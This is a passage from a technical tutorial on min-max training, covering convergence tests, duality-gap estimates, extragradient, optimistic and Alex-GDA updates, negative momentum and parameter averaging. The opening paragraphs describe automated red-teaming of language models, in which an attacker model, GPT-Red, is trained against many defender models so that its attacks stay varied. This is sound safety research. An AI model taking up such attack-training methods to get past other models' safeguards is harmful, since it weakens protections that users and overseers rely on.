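The defender's robustness to attacks outside its training set also rose fairly steadily. It rose faster and ended higher than when the defender faced a frozen attacker, whether or not that attacker could test its drafts.

Training the attacker alone gave the same kind of result as in Self-RedTeam. The attacker became strong against the defender it trained on, weaker against others, and more likely to settle on a few strategies. But in preliminary runs at OpenAI, an attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks even when its single defender was learning too, whereas Self-RedTeam's attacks stayed varied with one learning defender. This may be because Self-RedTeam's runs lasted only 200 steps and kept a penalty for straying from the original model. The two projects also differ in scale, tasks and rewards, so we can't tell from either result whether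 one learning defender is enough to keep attacks varied.

OpenAI's remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack. Suppose that one attack succeeds 90% of the time against defender A and 10% against defender B, and another does the reverse. If the two defenders appear equally often, an attacker that always uses the same attack succeeds half the time, while one that first identifies its defender succeeds 90% of the time, so the reward favours keeping both attacks. If one attack beat every defender, however, training against more of them would not prevent collapse.

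In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks found against one often failed against some of the others, so the attacker had adapted to each opponent. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for the single-defender runs, which makes it hard to judge how much the population helped.

OpenAI trains its production models on a different schedule from the experiments. It trained GPT-Red against a suite of defenders that included its released models up to GPT-5.5, then used GPT-Red's attacks as training data for GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of the attacker had supplied training data for each new model since GPT-5.2. The attacker and the defenders learn together within a self-play run, but training from one released model to the next is a form of phased alternation.

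## How can one tell whether a run has converged, and what steadies one that has not?

In ordinary training, a falling loss is good evidence of progress because the data stay the same. In min-max training, the adversary changes the data at every step, so the loss depends on both how good the learner is and how hard its current data are. The loss can fall because the adversary has become worse at producing hard data, or rise because the adversary has found a real weakness in the learner.

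A run's training loss can reach zero or look flat even though the run has not converged. In Słowik and Bottou's two-group example, a learner that trains to completion in every phase brings its training loss to zero each time, yet its worst-case loss is 0.96 after every phase. In the game θφ with alternating steps of η = 0.1 from θ = 0.5, φ = 0, the loss swings between about −0.12 and 0.13. Averaged over a full cycle around the equilibrium, it stays close to zero, the loss at the equilibrium, although neither player gets any closer to that point.

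### A fresh adversary against a frozen learner

The most direct test estimates the worst-case loss Φ(θ) of one saved learner:

1. Divide the data into three parts, one for training, one for finding an adversary and one for scoring.
2. Freeze the learner and train a new adversary against it on the second part until the loss stops rising.
3. Measure the learner's loss against that adversary on the third part.

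Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, recommend the three-way split because scoring an adversary on its own training data would give a biased estimate. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce realistic samples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator corresponds to the learner, since it minimises the objective, and the discriminator to the adversary, since it maximises it.

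The test takes little compute if the new adversary starts from the current adversary's weights. For image GANs it took about 7 seconds, compared with 120 for the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard score that compares generated and real images (lower is better). Suppose a run takes 100,000 alternating steps, or 200,000 gradient evaluations. Testing ten checkpoints with 2,000 adversary steps each adds 20,000 evaluations, or 10%.

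The result is only a lower bound on Φ, apart from sampling error, because a better adversary might do more damage. A weak test can be very misleading: in image classification, a collapsed network scored 86.7% against one-step attacks but 0.0% against a multi-step attack.

Starting from the current adversary's weights can also fail, because if the gradient there is zero, the copy never moves and the test returns the current loss as the worst case. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, add random noise to the copy's starting weights, because gradient ascent from most points near a saddle moves away from it. Noise works less reliably when the loss is flat over a whole region. In the earlier objective max(θx, 0)² with θ = 1, gradient ascent reaches the worst input after a small push to the right from x = 0, but doesn't move after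 a push to the left, where the loss is flat, so several restarts are safer than one.

The test also measures only one moment of the run. If φ must lie between −1 and 1 in the game θφ, the worst-case loss is |θ|, which swings between 0 and about 0.5 as the players circle. Each full circle takes 63 steps, so a test every 63 steps would give almost the same reading each time. Testing several late checkpoints at uneven intervals avoids this.

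### Saved learners against saved adversaries

One can look for a cycle by saving the learner and the adversary at regular points in the run, then measuring the loss of every saved learner against every saved adversary. With 20 copies of each, this takes 400 evaluations without gradients and storage for 40 sets of weights.

The next table shows the grid for the circling run of θφ, with copies saved half a turn apart:

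| | Adversary from step 16 | Step 47 | Step 79 | Step 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner from step 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Step 31 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Step 63 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Step 94 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Every learner after the first does well against the adversary saved just before it. But the learner from step 63 does as badly against the adversary from step 16 as the learner from step 0 did, so it has forgotten what it learned in between. If the learner were making lasting progress, the losses in each column would decrease from top to bottom. OpenAI used the same idea to test GPT-Red and found that later attackers beat early defenders as well as late ones.

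The grid contains only opponents that the run has produced. Sidheekh and colleagues object that the worst opponent for a given learner may never have appeared, so the grid misses any weakness that no saved adversary exploits. Michel and colleagues' checkpoint rule has the same limitation because it also scores saved learners against saved adversaries. A fresh adversary can find such weaknesses, so it complements the grid.

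### Estimating the duality gap

The duality gap measures how much the two players could gain in total if each deviated while the other stayed fixed. To estimate it, one trains a copy of the adversary against the frozen learner, which gives a loss M₁, and a copy of the learner against the frozen adversary, which gives a loss M₂. The estimated gap is M₁ − M₂.

In θφ without bounds on the players, the true gap is infinite everywhere except at the equilibrium, as Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, point out. The estimate is still useful. If each copy takes *k* steps with a learning rate of 0.1, then

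$$M_1 - M_2 = 0.1\,k\,(\theta^2 + \phi^2)$$

With *k* = 10, this estimate equals the squared distance from the solution. It grows by 1% a step under simultaneous updates and stays near 0.25 under alternating updates. The estimate is proportional to *k*, so two runs can be compared only if their copies take the same number of steps.

Grnarova and colleagues found the same patterns in GANs. On mixtures of Gaussians, the gap went to zero in runs that learned the true distribution and was large and oscillating in unstable runs. When a generator of handwritten digits settled on producing a single digit, the gap was flat but above zero, so both its level and its trend matter. In another run, the gap stayed small until about step 40,000 and then rose as the generator collapsed, so watching it would have shown when to stop training.

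On CIFAR-10 the gap ranked four GAN variants in the same order as FID. It took 27 seconds to compute, and most of that time presumably went on the copy of the generator. During training, however, the gap's correlation with FID was only 0.32 for the variant without regularisation, while M₁, the loss against a fresh discriminator alone, had a correlation of 0.88. Grnarova and colleagues suspect that the generator was improving while the discriminator got worse. M₁ is therefore a better measure than the gap for anyone who keeps only the learner.

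The gap can also be positive at the right answer, the learner with the lowest worst-case loss. In Słowik and Bottou's example, that learner belongs to no equilibrium. M₁ is 0.76 and M₂ is at most 0.48, so the gap is at least 0.28. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan, 2021) proposes a variant for games that may have no Nash equilibrium.

### Looking ahead before moving

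If a test shows that the players are circling, several changes to the update can make them spiral inwards. In the pseudocode, a hat marks a point where the algorithm only computes gradients.

```
EXTRAGRADIENT
repeat:
    θ̂ = θ − η·∇θ L(θ, φ)
    φ̂ = φ + η·∇φ L(θ, φ)
    θ = θ − η·∇θ L(θ̂, φ̂)        # moves from the old θ
    φ = φ + η·∇φ L(θ̂, φ̂)        # moves from the old φ

OPTIMISTIC GDA
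repeat:
    g = ∇θ L(θ, φ);  h = ∇φ L(θ, φ)
    θ = θ − η·(2g − previous g)
    φ = φ + η·(2h − previous h)

ALEX-GDA
repeat:
    g = ∇θ L(θ, φ̂)
    θ̂ = θ − γ·η·g;   θ = θ − η·g
    h = ∇φ L(θ̂, φ)
    φ̂ = φ + δ·η·h;   φ = φ + η·h
```

*Extragradient* takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original point. In θφ, starting from θ = 0.5 and φ = 0, the trial step leads to θ = 0.5 and φ = 0.05. The real step then moves θ to 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.495 and φ to 0.05. In general,

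$$\theta' = (1-\eta^2)\theta - \eta\phi, \qquad \phi' = (1-\eta^2)\phi + \eta\theta$$

so each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 − η² + η⁴. At η = 0.1 the distance shrinks by 0.5% a step, about as fast as simultaneous steps make it grow. After 1,000 steps it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.003, whereas simultaneous steps would have taken it to 72.

*Optimistic* updates avoid the second round of gradients by extrapolating the next gradient from the last two. If the gradient has just risen from 0.3 to 0.4, the update uses 0.5. They require only enough extra memory to store one old gradient per player.

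Lee and colleagues introduced *Alex-GDA*, in which each player takes a normal step, but the other player computes its gradient as if that step had been γ or δ times as long. Setting γ = 0 and δ = 1 gives simultaneous steps, and setting both to 1 gives alternating steps. They prove that, with suitable learning rates, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step on bilinear games exactly when γ + δ is above 2. Alternating steps just miss this condition, since they have γ + δ = 2.

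Alex-GDA also improves the rate for objectives that curve upwards in θ and downwards in φ, using two gradients per iteration, as plain GDA does. The number of iterations is proportional to κ_θ + κ_φ + κ_θφ. If κ_θ and κ_φ are both 100 and κ_θφ is 1,000, that sum is 1,200, compared with at most 20,200 for alternating steps. Extragradient cannot improve on Alex-GDA's order and needs four gradients per iteration.

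### Braking and stepping backwards

Ordinary momentum adds part of the previous move to the current one. In min-max games this makes the spiral worse, so *negative momentum* subtracts part of it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, \phi_t) - m\,(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

With negative momentum, the model subtracts a fraction *m* of its previous step from each new gradient step, and the adversary then does the same using the new θ. On the objective θφ with a small learning rate η, each round reduces the squared distance to the equilibrium by a fraction of about 2η²*m*/(1 + *m*)³. That fraction is zero for plain alternation (*m* = 0) and largest at *m* = ½. Shugart and colleagues used the same value of *m* to prove that alternating steps with negative momentum converge on every smooth convex-concave game, with a learning rate of 1/(5L), where L is the most that gradients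 change per unit of distance. The steps must alternate, because negative momentum with simultaneous steps diverges on θφ at every setting.

Shugart and Altschuler keep the GDA update and change only the learning rates, making some of them negative. On θφ, the players first step simultaneously with rates *h* for the learner and −*h* for the adversary, so the adversary moves backwards. They then swap signs for the second step. Starting again from θ = 0.5 and φ = 0 with *h* = 0.1, the first step gives θ = 0.5 and φ = −0.05, and the second gives θ = 0.495 and φ = 0. The sideways movements cancel, and both parameters shrink by *h*², or 1%, every two steps. Shugart and Altschuler compare this with parallel parking, where moving forwards and backwards at slightly different angles shifts a car sideways. They also prove that no schedule can converge on θφ unless its rates change over time, differ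 between the players and are sometimes negative.

On bilinear games, two such steps are equivalent to one step of gradient descent on half the squared length of the gradient. Both players then work toward the same stationary point, which is not always a good one. For a learner alone with loss −θ², this schedule converges to θ = 0, where the loss is highest. The schedule can also fail on convex-concave games whose gradients are not linear. For those games, Shugart and Altschuler use a randomised version, which is about four times slower on θφ.

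At η = 0.1, the methods compare as follows on θφ:

| Method | Change in distance per step | Steps to halve the distance | Gradient evaluations to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Grows 0.5% | Never | Never |
| Alternating | Circles | Never | Never |
| Extragradient | Shrinks 0.5% | 139 | 557 |
| Optimistic | Shrinks 0.5% | 137 | 273 |
| Alex-GDA, γ = 2, δ = 1 | Shrinks 0.5% | 138 | 276 |
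| Negative momentum, *m* = ½ | Shrinks 0.15% | 467 | 935 |
| Negative learning rates | Shrinks 0.5% | 138 | 276 |

Tuning each method would change these figures. Alex-GDA with learning rates of 1 and γ = 2 solves this game exactly in two steps, so a game with one parameter per player is a poor guide to how the methods rank on harder problems.

### Noise and large learning rates

Noisy gradients limit all of this. According to *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025), extragradient with minibatch gradients reaches only a neighbourhood of the solution. On θφ, if every gradient carries an independent error with standard deviation σ, the squared distance from the solution settles at an average of about 2σ². With σ = 0.1, the players stay about 0.14 away. Reducing η does not help, because the pull towards the solution and the effect of the noise both shrink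 in proportion to η². Making the real step smaller than the trial step does help. With a trial step of 0.1 and a real step of 0.01, the players stay about 0.03 away, but halving the distance takes about 730 steps.

Extragradient also needs a suitable learning rate. *RAMPAGE* (2026) tested it by training a logistic regression model on a small medical data set against an adversary that perturbs the inputs. Raising the learning rate slightly left training stuck far from the solution.

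A large learning rate can also spoil training when the adversary isn't the problem. In ordinary logistic regression, it makes the loss jump around at first and then fall steadily. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that the steady fall may never come when an adversary perturbs the inputs. For any size of perturbation and any number of steps, there is a data set on which the optimisation error, the gap between the loss reached and the lowest possible loss, stays above a positive constant that depends only on the size of the perturbation. The loss also rises at infinitely many steps. A loss that still jumps late in training may therefore come from the learner's own learning rate, and lowering that rate alone is an easy way to check.

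### Averaging the parameters

When the players circle the solution, the average of their parameters over the run lies near it. The proofs that this average converges in matrix games, such as those of Nan and colleagues and of Tao and Zheng, use an average that weights every step equally. In practice a *running average* is more convenient. After each step, the algorithm multiplies the old average by a decay rate *d* and adds 1 − *d* times the new parameters.

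A running average helps only if it covers more than a full turn. For the circling run of θφ, with a radius of 0.5 and 63 steps per turn, the average itself moves in a smaller circle:

| Decay rate *d* | Approximate memory | Radius of the average's circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.005 |

When *d* is close to 1, the starting parameters influence the average for longer. With *d* = 0.999, they still make up 37% of it after 1,000 steps.

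The argument for averaging assumes that the loss is convex in θ, but a neural network's loss is not. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, *w*₁*w*₂, and the correct output is 1. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both output 1, but their average, (0, 0), outputs 0. Shugart and Altschuler call averaged GANs "nonsensical models" for this reason. In examples from Hsieh and colleagues, averaging also made a cycling run appear to settle at a point that was not stationary.

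That verdict is too harsh for weight averages over a short stretch of training, when the weights stay in a region where the loss is roughly convex. Running averages raised robust accuracy in Pan's comparison of image classifiers, and they mattered more than any other component in AdvGame. One can also average the predictions of several saved learners instead of their weights. Cross-entropy is convex in the predicted probabilities, so the argument holds for any network, but using ten saved learners takes ten times as much computation per prediction.

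### Where the gains vanish in practice

The theoretical ranking of these methods comes largely from analyses of simultaneous steps, and alternating steps already give much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10 with and without optimistic updates. The optimistic updates helped with simultaneous steps but made little difference with alternating ones. On quadratic games with 100 parameters per player, the best negative momentum for alternating steps was roughly zero. These games have curvature in both players' parameters, which already damps the rotation, whereas the game θφ has none.

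How much a look-ahead adds depends on how hard the game is. These are the average numbers of gradient evaluations that Lee and colleagues needed on two quadratic games, after tuning each method:

| Method | All condition numbers 10 | All condition numbers 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1,974 | 104,221 |
| Alternating | 106 | 568 |
| Extragradient | 134 | 309 |
| Optimistic | 133 | 281 |
| Alex-GDA | 63 | 139 |

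Plain alternation beat extragradient and optimism on the easier game and lost to them on the harder one. Alex-GDA won both, but its advantage was less consistent on image generation. Lee and colleagues report these FID scores, with standard deviations in brackets, for players that use the Adam optimiser:

| Data set | Simultaneous | Alternating | Alex-GDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 3.97 (1.3) | 1.85 (0.3) | 1.53 (0.3) |
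| CIFAR-10 | 45.0 (1.2) | 24.2 (1.7) | 23.8 (1.5) |
| LSUN (bedrooms) | 131.2 (8.4) | 9.0 (1.2) | 6.3 (0.6) |

Alternation accounts for nearly all the improvement. Alex-GDA's additional gain is clear only on the bedroom images, and on CIFAR-10 it is well within the spread. Alex-GDA also has two more settings to tune, and the best δ ranged from 1.2 to 4 across the three data sets.

Recent work on larger networks focuses on balancing how fast the two players learn. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Updates for the Win*, note that optimisers which adapt each player's learning rate to its own past gradients can fail to converge unless the ratio of the initial learning rates is right. In their method, AdaSGDA, the adversary's step shrinks as its own accumulated gradients grow, but the learner's shrinks according to whichever player's total is larger. If the learner's total is 2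 and the adversary's is 10, the learner divides its step by 10 instead of 2. This slows the learner while the adversary is still changing quickly. The method also replaces each update matrix with a nearby one that moves equally far in every direction, as the Muon optimiser does.

Zhai and colleagues trained image classifiers and language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters against an adversary that perturbs the inputs. AdaSGDA beat the methods they compared it with, including a min-max version of Muon, and was less sensitive to the initial learning rate. The gain over Muon suggests that the rule for balancing the players' speeds matters, since both methods use the same kind of update. The experiments did not include extragradient or optimism, so it is unclear whether a look-ahead still helps once the speeds are balanced. The method is also less automatic than the term "parameter-free"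 suggests, because in the theorem the learning rates and batch size depend on the planned length of the run.

### From symptom to remedy

Some failures look alike in the loss curve, so a fresh-adversary test is worth running before changing anything. More adversary steps help when the adversary is too weak, but they can destabilise training when the adversary is already too strong for the learner's learning rate.

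| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings in the loss or the parameters keep growing | Divergence, from simultaneous steps under strong coupling or too high a learning rate for the learner | Alternate the steps, then lower the learner's rate | Alternation may need a second backward pass; a lower rate needs more steps |
| The grid of saved players repeats, and the estimated gap stays flat above zero | Cycling | Penalise the adversary, use optimism or Alex-GDA, or keep a running average longer than one cycle | A penalty changes the objective; the others need extra memory or tuning |
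| The adversary keeps producing one kind of example | Adversary collapse, often against a learner that does not adapt | Train the learner at the same time, strengthen the KL penalty, or use several different learners | Each extra learner needs computation; a stronger penalty allows only milder attacks |
| Training loss is low, but a fresh adversary finds a high loss | Adversary too weak | Take more adversary steps, add random restarts, or raise the adversary's learning rate | K adversary steps take K + 1 gradient evaluations per learner step |
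| The loss jumps after each learner step, results vary by random seed, or accuracy falls towards chance | Adversary too strong for the learner's learning rate, or too free to choose hopeless data | Lower the learner's rate, take fewer adversary steps, or tighten the penalty | Slower training, or protection against smaller shifts only |
| One group holds almost all the weight, but its loss no longer falls | Weight stuck on noise or on data that no model can learn | Subtract the loss of a reference model, or reward the adversary for regret | Training a reference model or a second agent |
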